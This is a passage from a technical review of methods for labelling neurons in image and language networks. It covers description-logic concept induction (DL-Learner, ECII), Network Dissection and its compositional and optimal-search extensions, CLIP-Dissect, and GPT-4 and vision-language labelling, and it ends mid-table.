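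This limits coverage for neurons. Suppose four bedroom photographs have identical lists of annotations, but three activate the neuron strongly and one weakly. Any expression must treat all four alike, so it gets at least one wrong, even if the pictures clearly differ in colour or layout. Richer annotations can help distinguish the photographs, which a better search can't do.

An expression that fits every example may also be useless. In the warehouse example, "contains a truck, timber or a clock" has full coverage because each object appears in one positive photograph and no negative ones. But the expression only lists an object peculiar to each positive photograph, so it would probably fail on a fourth. Learners therefore have a practical reason to prefer short expressions.

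### Top-down search in DL-Learner

DL-Learner starts from the broadest expression, ⊤, and makes it more specific step by step. A refinement operator is a rule that turns an expression into a set of more specific ones. Lehmann and Hitzler's operator can, among other things,

- replace ⊤ with a broad class, a negated class, "some", "only" or an "or" of these;
- replace a class with one directly below it in the hierarchy;
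- replace the class inside a "not" with one directly above it;
- narrow the part that follows "some" or "only";
- add a further condition with "and".

Every member of a more specific expression is also a member of the broader one, so refining an expression never brings back a positive it excludes. If the learner must include all positives, it can drop "contains a door" and all its refinements as soon as p2 fails the test. It can still reach "contains a door or timber" from ⊤, because the operator can introduce "or" when it refines ⊤.

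Lehmann and Hitzler illustrate the search with a classic puzzle about drawings of trains. The trains on the left are positive examples, those on the right are negative examples, and the knowledge base describes the shape, length and load of each car. Lehmann and Hitzler measure an expression's length by counting its classes, relations, connectives and the symbols ∃ and ∀.

1. The search begins with ⊤ and then Train, which both include every example. The other single classes lose too many positives, so the learner drops them.
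2. At length 3 it reaches ∃hasCar.⊤ ("has a car") and refines this to ∃hasCar.Closed ("has a closed car"), which includes all the positives and two negatives.
3. It later returns to this expression and allows a length of 5. One of the refinements is ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), "has a car that is closed and short". It includes every positive and no negative, and no shorter expression does.

To choose which expression to refine next, the learner computes a score:

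score = accuracy + 0.5 × gain − 0.02 × n.

Accuracy is the same as coverage. Gain is the improvement over the expression the current one came from, and n is the length up to which the learner has already explored refinements of the current expression. Each extra unit of length therefore offsets two percentage points of accuracy. After several unsuccessful attempts on one expression, the learner moves to another.

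The limit on length also solves a theoretical problem. Ideally, a refinement operator would reach every more specific expression, produce finitely many at each step and never return one that merely rewords the original. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no operator for ALC can do all three. Their operator can produce infinitely many expressions at a step, so the learner generates only those up to the current length. They also prove that the search will eventually find an ALC solution if one exists, although the proof sets no useful limit on how long this takes.

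Stopping a learner early can produce shorter expressions that predict new cases as well as longer ones that fit the training examples better. In one experiment, the task was to predict which of 337 chemical compounds cause cancer, and a noise setting fixed the share of errors the learner would accept. At 32 percent, the expressions had an average length of 10.7, took 160 seconds to find and classified 67.4 percent of unseen compounds correctly. At 28 percent, the average length rose to 29.6 and the time to 3,158 seconds, but accuracy on unseen compounds was 66.5 percent.

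CELOE, a later algorithm in DL-Learner, also searches from the top down but prefers short expressions more strongly. Lehmann, Auer and colleagues designed it to suggest definitions to people editing an ontology, who expect an immediate answer (*Class expression learning for ontology engineering*, 2011). They say it rarely produces long expressions but is almost certain to find any suitable short one. That suits neuron labels, which people have to read, though a neuron that responds to several unrelated things might need a long expression joined by "or".

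CELOE can still be slow because it has to score thousands of expressions, and finding the members of each can require many calls to a reasoner.

### ECII and the single call to a reasoner

In *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, Sarker and Hitzler (2018) report running into this problem when they tried to extend the warehouse trials. One DL-Learner run on the scene data could take more than two hours, and they expected to need thousands of runs. Their alternative, ECII (pronounced "easy"), works in three stages and calls the reasoner once per run.

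1. Choose a finite set of more complex class expressions that use only "and" and "some", with at most three of each by default, and give each a name of its own.
2. Call a reasoner once to find out which named classes every individual belongs to, and store the answers.
3. Build candidate descriptions from these classes and test them by comparing the stored sets.

The third stage involves no refinement operator. ECII assembles candidates of a fixed form which, for a single relation, is

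A ⊓ ∃contains.((B₁ ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ D₂ ⊔ …)) ⊔ (B₂ ⊓ ¬(…)) ⊔ …).

An example would be "contains a vehicle that is neither a car nor a bus, or else a road". This form cannot express "contains no floor", so it excludes two of the five warehouse solutions listed above. ECII also requires data in which images are linked to their objects but the objects are not linked to each other. Lists of annotated objects meet this requirement, while facts such as "the lamp is on the table" do not.

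ECII first keeps the 50 best parts of the form B ⊓ ¬(…), then the best combinations of up to three parts, and finally scores whole descriptions. The early rounds count objects instead of images, which can distort the selection. The warehouse positives contain 23 listed objects and the negatives 13. "Road" covers three positive objects and excludes all 13 negative ones, so it scores 16/36. A class that covered five objects in p1 and nothing elsewhere would score 18/36, although "road" separates the photographs perfectly and the other class misses two of the three positives. This does no harm with six photographs, since there are few classes to choose from. With hundreds, ECII could discard a good class before comparing any images.

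By default, ECII also discards every class that occurs among both the positives and the negatives. If a neuron responds to beds but does not activate for one bedroom, this rule would remove "bed". Users can switch the rule off, which on the smallest scene problem raised ECII's own accuracy score from 0.744 to 1.000 and increased the running time from 2 to 24 seconds.

Sarker and Hitzler compared ECII, at its default settings, with DL-Learner's CELOE on nine problems, six of which are in the table. Size is the number of logical statements in the ontology. A full reasoner checked the accuracies.

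| Problem | Size | DL-Learner: time, accuracy | ECII: time, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 273 | 0.01 s, 1.000 | 0.05 s, 1.000 |
| Moral reasoning | 4,666 | 0.1 s, 1.000 | 5.5 s, 0.785 |
| Scenes I | 4,714 | 577 s, 0.926 | 2 s, 0.416 |
| Scenes II | 7,300 | 983 s, 1.000 | 21 s, 0.673 |
| Scenes III | 12,193 | stopped at 4,500 s, 0.375 | 51 s, 0.937 |
| Scenes IV | 47,468 | stopped at 4,500 s, 0.375 | 116 s, not measured |

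On the two smaller scene problems, ECII was about 290 and 47 times as fast as DL-Learner but much less accurate. On the two larger ones, the best description DL-Learner found in 75 minutes was "contains something", which is true of every image, so its score is just the share of images that are positive examples. ECII had no speed advantage on the five problems that did not involve scenes, and was slower on four of them. ECII is therefore most useful where DL-Learner is too slow to use, such as when the hierarchy is large and there are many neurons to explain.

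ECII's own score can also be too high. On the smallest scene problem it averaged 0.744, while the accuracy of its results was 0.416 when computed with a full reasoner. The gap may come from descriptions that contain "not". ECII treats an object as "not a car" when no stored fact makes it a car, but a full reasoner needs a statement that rules out its being a car. Sarker and Hitzler suggest checking a few of the best candidates with a full reasoner before accepting one, which would use up some of the time ECII saves.

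### Two million classes and exact matching

SUMO was large enough for the warehouse trials, but the later work on neurons used a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia's categories and links. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues argue that such a broad vocabulary spares researchers from choosing candidate concepts themselves, a choice that could bias the labels. (They also describe ECII as using refinement operators, which Sarker and Hitzler expressly rule out.)

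To connect the images with this hierarchy, they build a small ontology for each image from its list of objects, leaving out object outlines, information about parts and the name of the scene. For a picture from the "kitchen" category, the learner therefore receives only the objects in it. ECII then merges the small ontologies with the Wikipedia hierarchy, and can save time by removing classes unrelated to the dataset.

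An object is assigned to a class only if their names are identical, meaning they have an edit distance of 0. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. Allowing a distance of 1 would catch some spelling variants, but it would also match "boat" with "goat".

Exact matching prevents such errors but introduces others. If annotators write "couch" and the hierarchy has only "sofa", the object is left out of the hierarchy. Exact matching can also put a word with two meanings in the wrong place. The list for p3 in the warehouse example includes a clock, a hand and a face, and the hand and face presumably belong to the clock. Matching by name alone could place them under human body parts, and K would then entail that the photograph contains a body part.

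With two million classes, there are also more equally good descriptions, as there were when broader terms were added to extracted rules. If every image with a car also contains a member of "vehicle", "machine" and a dozen narrower or broader categories, several of these may have the same coverage.

### Newer learners and faster reasoning

Demir, Baci and colleagues (2025) report in *Ontolearn* that DL-Learner has not been actively maintained since its last release in 2021. Their replacement is a Python library that includes nine newer learners alongside CELOE and its older relative OCEL. One of them, EvoLearner, generates expressions by mutation and recombination, and others use neural networks to propose expressions directly. Ontolearn can also query an external database when a knowledge base has more than 100 million facts and is difficult to load into memory. Demir and colleagues report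 no speed or accuracy measurements, so they demonstrate only a wider choice of learners and use at a larger scale. By default, the Ontolearn version of CELOE returns at most ten expressions, so a list of ten equally good answers may be incomplete.

*Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2026) shows how to find an expression's members faster by storing and combining the results of earlier searches. For example, a program that has already found the images with a road and the images with a window can intersect the two sets to find the images with both. On the cancer data, this reduced OCEL's average running time from more than 100 seconds to under 20, and on Vicodi, another large dataset, it reduced CELOE's from about 135 seconds to about 100. EvoLearner gained nothing because it evaluates most of its expressions only once. A simpler cache that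 reused results only for identical expressions brought little or no improvement. The paper's method computes "not C" as everything outside the known members of C, so it also treats a missing fact as false.

Kouagou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *NIR*, replace exact reasoning with a neural network that estimates the probability that an individual belongs to an expression. They compared four versions of the network with an exact reasoner, Pellet, on eight datasets. The average overlap (IoU) between the members found by the network and those found by Pellet ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 across versions and datasets. The fastest version took up to 87.6 percent less time than Pellet, but all four were slower than Pellet on the two smallest datasets, which have 20 and 148 individuals.

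Approximate retrieval could be useful for images with incomplete annotations, because a network may infer a likely fact from similar cases. When Kouagou and colleagues deleted some of the facts at random, one version matched or outperformed Pellet on several datasets, though every method did much worse on three others. However, the estimates can depend on how an expression is written. For an eel, the probability of being "not an eel" was 0.713 without brackets around the expression and 0.288 with them. The two expressions are logically identical, but with the usual threshold of 0.5, only the bracketed one gives the right answer.

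Neither the caching study nor the retrieval study tested its method on descriptions of neurons. The methods may help less there, because a survey of neurons uses the same images and hierarchy for every neuron. A program could work out once which images contain which classes and reuse the answers for the whole network. Most of the remaining work would then be comparing stored sets.

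## Searching for logical formulas over image regions

In the warehouse trials, the learner had a list of the objects in each photograph but not their positions. A convolutional neuron's activation map shows where in a photograph the neuron responds, and one family of methods compares those positions with the positions of annotated concepts. These methods need a dataset that labels each concept's pixels, but no ontology. Their formulas combine concepts only with AND, OR and NOT.

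### Network Dissection and single concepts

The first method of this kind, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), gave each neuron a single concept. It used Broden, a dataset merged from five annotated image collections, whose concepts range from colours and textures to objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. The method enlarges a neuron's activation map to the size of the annotations and marks the positions with the top 0.5 percent of activations, which produces a mask where each position is on or off. Every concept has a mask too, and the neuron's label is the concept whose mask has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron's mask over the whole dataset.

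Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. IoUs are this low partly because of the threshold on activations. The perfect sky detector described earlier would score only 0.05, because its mask contains a twentieth of the sky. A neuron with a low IoU can also be good at detecting whole objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a neuron labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. On photographs from a different dataset, a simple threshold on the neuron's highest activation distinguished aircraft from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

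In the 2017 study, human raters looked at image patches that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether its label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, they accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden had too few concepts for simple colours and textures. Both comparisons exclude neurons whose human-written labels raters had rejected.

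Bau and colleagues also tested whether any mixture of neurons would match concepts as well as single neurons do. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the matches depended on using the network's own neurons.

### An IoU worked out by hand

The following invented picture has twelve positions. Each cell lists the concepts annotated at that position, and bold type marks the five positions in the neuron's mask.

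| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sky, blue | sky, blue | tree | tree |
| 2 | water, blue | water, blue | **water** | **water** |
| 3 | water, blue | **water** | **water** | **tree** |

"Water" covers seven positions, four of which are in the neuron's mask. The union has 5 + 7 − 4 = 8 positions, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5. Two formulas show what the connectives can do:

- "Water OR tree" covers ten positions, including all five in the mask. The union is ten, so the IoU is 5/10 = 0.5, no better than "water" alone.
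- "Water AND NOT blue" covers four positions, all of them in the mask. The union is five, so the IoU is 4/5 = 0.8.

No formula built from these annotations scores higher. The neuron is also active at D3, but D3 has the same annotation as C1 and D1, where the neuron is inactive. Adding "OR tree" to the second formula would match one more correct position but also two wrong ones, lowering the IoU to 5/7, or about 0.71. For a whole dataset, the method sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing.

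Positions outside the neuron's mask act as negative examples. IoU does not count negatives that the formula also leaves out, so a large surplus of negatives cannot inflate IoU the way it can inflate coverage. The connectives apply to each position separately, so "red AND car" covers only positions that are both red and part of a car. Scene labels cover the entire picture, so "table AND dining room" covers the tables in pictures of dining rooms.

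### Beam search for longer formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and used 1,105 annotated concepts.

1. Turn the neuron's activations into a mask, with the same 0.5 percent threshold as before.
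2. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
3. Attach every other concept to each of the ten with AND, OR or AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas. Compute their IoUs and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length, counted in concepts, and return the best formula found.

This is beam search, and the ten formulas kept at each step are the beam. It saves time by extending only the formulas in the beam, so it can miss a good formula whose first two concepts score poorly.

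The average IoU rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and formulas with more than ten concepts added little. One neuron's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, covered a broader group that included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields.

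Some increase was inevitable, because raising the limit adds formulas without removing any. Longer formulas also made the labels look more specific. Only 42 percent of the single-concept labels belonged to just one neuron ("pool table" was assigned to 15), compared with 97 percent of formulas with up to three concepts. The greater variety may reflect real differences between neurons, but with billions of formulas available, even two very similar neurons are unlikely to get the same one.

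To find out whether the formulas describe anything coherent, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 88 (69 percent) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31 percent) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful cases divide as follows:

- For 50 neurons, the words in the formula were related, such as several kinds of tower.
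- For 28, the words seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe vertical rails, for which the dataset has no concept.
- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept by excluding part of it, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The division depends on what the person looking at the images notices. Someone who missed the vertical rails would have counted that neuron as polysemantic.

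### From overlap to use

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that because overlap between two masks is a correlation, Network Dissection does not reveal whether removing a neuron would affect how the network handles the concept. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by setting neurons to zero in VGG-16, another scene classifier. The four neurons whose individual removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Removing the 20 neurons most important for ski resorts lowered it to 53.5 percent, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

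The network clearly uses these neurons to recognise ski resorts. Their labels are less certain, because setting the "snow" neuron to zero also removes its response to everything else, including things the dataset has no concept for.

Mu and Andreas instead used the formulas to choose changes to the input. The neuron for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in such a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake. Another neuron contributes to the prediction "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied.

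They also applied the method to language, using a network that takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mainly words and parts of speech that occur in either sentence. One neuron's formula centred on the word "nobody" in the second sentence. In one example, the first sentence said that three women were preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second said that the ladies were cooking. Changing the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network predict a contradiction, though the two sentences don't contradict each other.

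Predicting how an edit will change the model's output is a harder test for a formula than overlapping with the neuron's activations. But these examples were selected, and editing an image or sentence affects many neurons at once, so the neuron in question may not have caused the changed prediction. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

A high IoU also does not mean that a neuron helps the network give correct answers. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. Accuracy rose with IoU in the image classifier (a correlation of 0.31) but fell with IoU in the language network (−0.60). They suggest that a few words are not enough to determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that a simple formula describes well probably reflects a shortcut. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether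 the available concepts suit the task.

### Formulas for several activation ranges

Mu and Andreas described only the top 0.5 percent of activations. The five-range method of La Rosa and colleagues, explained earlier, requires five searches per neuron, and an ordinary beam search took more than an hour.

A faster version of the search first estimates the highest IoU each candidate formula could have, using the sizes and rough outlines of the concept masks. If that estimate is too low for the formula to enter the beam, the program skips the exact calculation. This cut the average number of exact calculations per neuron from 39,656 to 129, and the time to under two minutes. The estimate is never too low, so the result is the same as with ordinary beam search.

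The average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest. Almost all the labels in the lowest range were the default colour labels described earlier. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of each image, so they overlap heavily even if the neuron does not respond to colour. IoU is therefore a poor way to compare how well formulas describe ranges that cover areas of very different sizes.

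La Rosa and colleagues also repeated the inspection of 128 neurons. They counted a neuron as coherent only if its labels in all five ranges were related. By this stricter standard, about 85 percent were polysemantic, compared with 31 percent in the earlier study. They describe the judgement as subjective and the figure as only an indication.

### Finding the best formula

Beam search gives no guarantee that a better formula does not exist. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present a search that always finds the best one, under three assumptions that earlier work had also made:

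- No concept occurs twice in a formula.
- A formula grows by one concept at a time. "(A OR B) AND C" is allowed, but "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" is not.
- A connective never makes a formula true at a position where both of its parts are false. OR, AND and AND NOT all meet this condition.

With c concepts, three connectives and at most three concepts per formula, the number of formulas is

c + 3c(c − 1) + 9c(c − 1)(c − 2).

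For the 1,198 concepts in their version of Broden, this is about 15 billion. Each formula requires a comparison with the neuron's mask at many positions, and La Rosa and Gilpin put the total for Mu and Andreas's setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If each formula took 0.005 seconds, the time they assume, checking all 15 billion would take about two and a half years for a single neuron. (Their own estimate of 400 million hours appears to allow 0.005 seconds for each operation instead of each formula.)

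Their algorithm avoids most of this work by calculating an upper and a lower bound on IoU for each unfinished formula. No extension of the formula can exceed the upper bound, and at least one is certain to reach the lower bound. If a formula's upper bound is below the highest lower bound found so far, the algorithm discards the formula and all its extensions.

The twelve-position picture shows why this is safe. "Tree" shares one position with the neuron's mask, which has five. Adding concepts with AND or AND NOT can only remove positions, so the intersection stays at one or less and the union at five or more. No such extension can score above 1/5 = 0.2. Since "water" already scores 0.5, the search can skip these extensions without computing their scores. It must keep extensions with OR for now, because they could add positions.

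The bounds are tightest where concepts do not overlap. At a position annotated only as "water", "water AND" any other concept is false, and "water AND NOT" any other concept is true, so the algorithm can determine the result in advance. Where a position has several annotations, it can often compute only a range. The optimal search is therefore faster when concepts do not overlap. With 847 concepts that never overlap, it took about 91 seconds per neuron, compared with 450 for an ordinary beam search that kept five formulas. On Broden, where concepts often overlap, it took 96 minutes, about as long as the beam search. There, the optimal search computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average but estimated bounds for more than 100 million.

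La Rosa and Gilpin then used Broden to check how often beam search had missed the best formula. The two methods gave different results for 9 percent of neurons in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet-161. For one neuron, beam search returned "balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR dinette", which lists only settings and has an IoU of 0.088. The best formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", includes an object in a setting and has an IoU of 0.100.

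Some of these differences are only in how the formulas connect the same concepts, and the IoU is the same. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No photograph in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas cover the same positions. But the first suggests that the neuron would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, and there is no evidence for that. If we leave such cases out, beam search missed a formula with a higher IoU for roughly 7, 23 and 28 percent of neurons in the three networks. The improvements were small. Among the neurons with different results, the optimal search raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

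"Optimal" here means the highest IoU for a given set of images, list of concepts, activation range and maximum length, under the three assumptions above. It does not mean that the neuron computes the formula. The best formula for the balcony neuron has an IoU of 0.100, so nine in ten of the positions that the formula or the neuron's mask covers are in only one of them. A different concept list could produce another optimal formula for the same neuron. Because the search guarantees the best formula for its settings, running it longer will not improve a bad fit, and a researcher has to change the concepts, the images or the permitted formulas.

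### Segmentation models in place of annotators

Outlining every concept in thousands of images is expensive, and few datasets have such annotations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, which also builds formulas by beam search but only needs labels for which concepts are present in each image, not where they are. It scores a formula by how well the neuron's activation distinguishes images that satisfy the formula from images that do not.

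Another solution is to draw the masks with a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to each pixel. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 with a model trained on a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses CAT-Seg, which accepts any list of words, including words it had no training examples for. The researcher writes the list, CAT-Seg marks the pixels, and the search for formulas proceeds as before.

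They compared masks from three sources on two networks, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise bird species. The bird photographs had no suitable human annotations, so they probed the bird network with photographs of scenes when using the human masks. The table gives the average IoU for the highest of five activation ranges.

| Network | Human masks | Model with a fixed list | Model with an open list |
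|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 0.070 | 0.065 | **0.079** |
| Birds | 0.052 (scene photographs) | 0.029 | **0.077** |

The open list scored highest on both networks, but each IoU measures agreement with a different set of masks. A higher score could mean that CAT-Seg marks concepts more consistently than people do, or that it makes some of the same mistakes as the network under study. For the scene network, the labels from human masks and from CAT-Seg shared 56 percent of their concepts in the highest range. Some disagreements were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were errors, as when CAT-Seg labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

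The results for the bird network depended heavily on the probing images. With photographs of scenes, one neuron matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the average, although the network had been trained on birds. In a study with 100 participants, the labels from scene photographs scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.30 for labels from the open list. The model with a fixed list scored 2.59 for relevance but did best on whether its concepts appeared in the activated regions (3.83, compared with 3.32 for the open list). Many of its labels were simply "bird" or "animal", which are almost always true of photographs of birds and so give little information about any particular neuron.

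With an open list, researchers can also add concepts after looking at a neuron's images. One neuron in the scene network had been labeled "trade name" but seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the original list. After researchers added the missing concepts, the neuron's new label included them and had a higher IoU. CAT-Seg assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on a list, so adding a concept can reduce the number of pixels assigned to others. For example, adding "shop window" may shrink the mask for "building", and this may unintentionally change other neurons' labels that contain "building".

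## Using language and vision-language models to name the difference

CAT-Seg accepts any list of words, but a researcher still has to write the list. A large language model can supply the words. Its training text contains a lot of information about which things belong together, so a researcher can give it the positive and negative examples and ask what the positives have that the negatives lack.

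### GPT-4 as a concept learner

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to label the 64 neurons in the dense layer of their scene classifier. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the annotators' object lists, not the photographs, for all the positive images and for the reduced sample of negatives mentioned earlier, one image from each of the ten scene categories. They asked for the three classes of objects or general scenarios that best represent what the positives have and the negatives do not, and kept one of the three answers as the label. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 so that repeated runs would give nearly the same answers.

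Unlike ECII, this procedure does not check how many examples a description classifies correctly, so the answer may not separate the positives from the negatives. But GPT-4 can name things that are not on the lists. In a related experiment, it answered "supermarket" and "grocery store" for lists that included tomatoes, a cash register and shopping carts. ECII could give those answers only if its hierarchy placed one of the listed objects under such a class.

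### How CLIP-Dissect scores a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no object lists. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained together on images and matching texts. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same with a text. Training makes the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions, so multiplying the two vectors gives a score for how well a text fits an image. The method has three steps.

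1. Compute this score for every probing image and every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the neuron's activation for every image. If the neuron has an activation map, take the average.
3. Choose the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations.

The results depend heavily on how the third step measures a match. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better measure asks how well a word t fits the set B of most activating images, and subtracts a penalty for words that are common anyway:

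score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

Here p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities p(t | x) for all images x in B, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities p(t | x) come from the CLIP scores. Suppose B has three images. "Room" has a probability of 0.5 for each, and "bed" has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.125 and 0.08, so "room" fits slightly better. But if the general probability is 0.3 for "room" and 0.05 for "bed", then with λ = 1 the scores are log(0.125/0.3) = log 0.42 and log(0.08/0.05) = log 1.6, so "bed" scores higher.

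Oikarinen and Weng recommend a version in which each image belongs to B to a degree m between 0 and 1 and contributes the factor 1 + m(p(t | x) − 1) to the product. This factor is p(t | x), as before, when m = 1, and it is 1 when m = 0, so an image with m = 0 has no effect. An image with m = 0.2 and p(t | x) = 0.1 contributes 0.82, which counts only slightly against the word.

CLIP in effect replaces the annotators by estimating how well every word fits every image, so researchers can use any collection of images with any list of words. But the method makes little use of contrast. In the earlier example with twelve photographs, the rowing boats barely activate the neuron, so they would have almost no influence on p("boat" | B). They could count against "boat" only by making the word more common overall.

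CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng found the label a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. They also tested it on output neurons, whose correct label is the name of a category. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 percent of these neurons. Network Dissection found it for 44 percent, even though only Network Dissection used the human annotations.

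CLIP-Dissect gave only 22 different labels to the 64 neurons in the classifier that Dalal and colleagues studied. When they tested each method's labels on new images, they confirmed 19 different labels from concept induction, 14 from GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect.

### Which descriptions people prefer

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, asked people to compare the descriptions that GPT-4, ECII and human raters gave for 45 pairs of image sets. Each set contained eight photographs from one scene category, so a pair might contrast bakeries with apartment buildings. Each description listed seven concepts that the first set has and the second lacks.

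- GPT-4 worked from the object lists, with the temperature at 0.5 to allow more varied answers.
- ECII worked from the same lists, and its seven highest-rated concepts formed the description.
- Three human raters looked at the photographs without the lists. Their description began with concepts that all three had mentioned, followed by those that two had mentioned, and random picks from the rest filled any remaining places.

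Barua and colleagues recruited 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 15 of the 45 pairs and answered three questions about each. Every question showed two of the three descriptions, and the participant had to choose the more accurate one. Five further questions paired a human description with random words to check whether participants were paying attention. Barua and colleagues excluded the 35 people who failed more than one of these checks, leaving 265. (The numbers they report for people with no failures, one failure and several failures add up to 310, not 300. However, 265 people with 15 pairs each would make 3,975 choices per comparison, which matches the totals below.)

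| Comparison | Choices for the first | Choices for the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or ECII | 3,282 | 693 | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | 2,762 | 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 2,514 | 1,461 | 63% |

The full list in the 2026 article by Dalal and colleagues shows that the results varied widely between pairs. GPT-4 beat the human description for eight of the 45 pairs and lost to ECII for twelve. For bakeries, participants preferred GPT-4's description to the human one by 63 to 21. The human list included "women", which has little to do with bakeries, while ECII named objects without identifying the bakery. For beauty salons, participants preferred ECII to GPT-4 by 66 to 22. GPT-4's list included "public transport", perhaps because the object lists contained "streetcar" and "tram", by which the annotator may have meant a trolley for combs and scissors.

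This study measures how well people think a description fits two sets of images, not whether it fits a neuron, because Barua and colleagues sorted the photographs by scene rather than by activation. If a neuron responded to glass display cases, participants looking at its positive images might still prefer "bakery". The human raters also had an advantage because they could see the photographs, while the two programs had only the object lists. Because participants judged lists of seven concepts, one odd concept could spoil an otherwise good description, whereas a neuron's label is usually just the best candidate.

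### Describing both sets of images

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its results are little evidence of what current models can do. Many newer models accept images directly, so their descriptions can include colours, textures and other properties that annotators did not list. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL models a grid of nine images that strongly activate a sparse autoencoder feature and a second grid of similar images that activate it weakly. They asked the models for concepts present in the first grid but absent from the second. For comparison, they also ran the models with the first grid alone.

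The 600 labels for 200 features included an average of 529 different ones with both grids, compared with 390 with the first grid alone. Because more variety does not make labels more accurate, Bouanani and colleagues also used another image-text model to rate how well each label fits each image in a set, and correlated these ratings with the feature's activations. Adding the second grid significantly raised the correlation for all but one of the InternVL models, by over 18 percent in the best case.

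They also built contrast into the choice of a label from a word list. Let p be the CLIP vector of a positive image and n that of a similar image with a low activation, both of length 1. Their method replaces p with

v = p − γ(p · n)n,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It then combines the results for all the positive images and chooses the word with the most similar vector. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, but most of its top images show a cat in a carton. In a simplified case, p is 0.6 "carton" plus 0.8 "cat", and n is pure "cat". Without the subtraction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1 the "cat" part disappears, and with γ = 0.5 it shrinks to 0.4, so "carton" wins either way.

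For one feature, nearly all the top images showed spiders, and other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". The new method chose "spider web", and generated images of spider webs activated the feature strongly. But the subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the similar images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with elephants removed most of the meaning of "animal", and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

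Bouanani and colleagues compared methods by generating images from each label and measuring how strongly the images activated the neuron, as a percentage of its maximum activation. The table shows the averages for 200 neurons in ResNet-50, first with a fixed word list and then with labels from a vision-language model added to the list.

| Method | Fixed list | Plus labels from positives alone | Plus labels from both sets |
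|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
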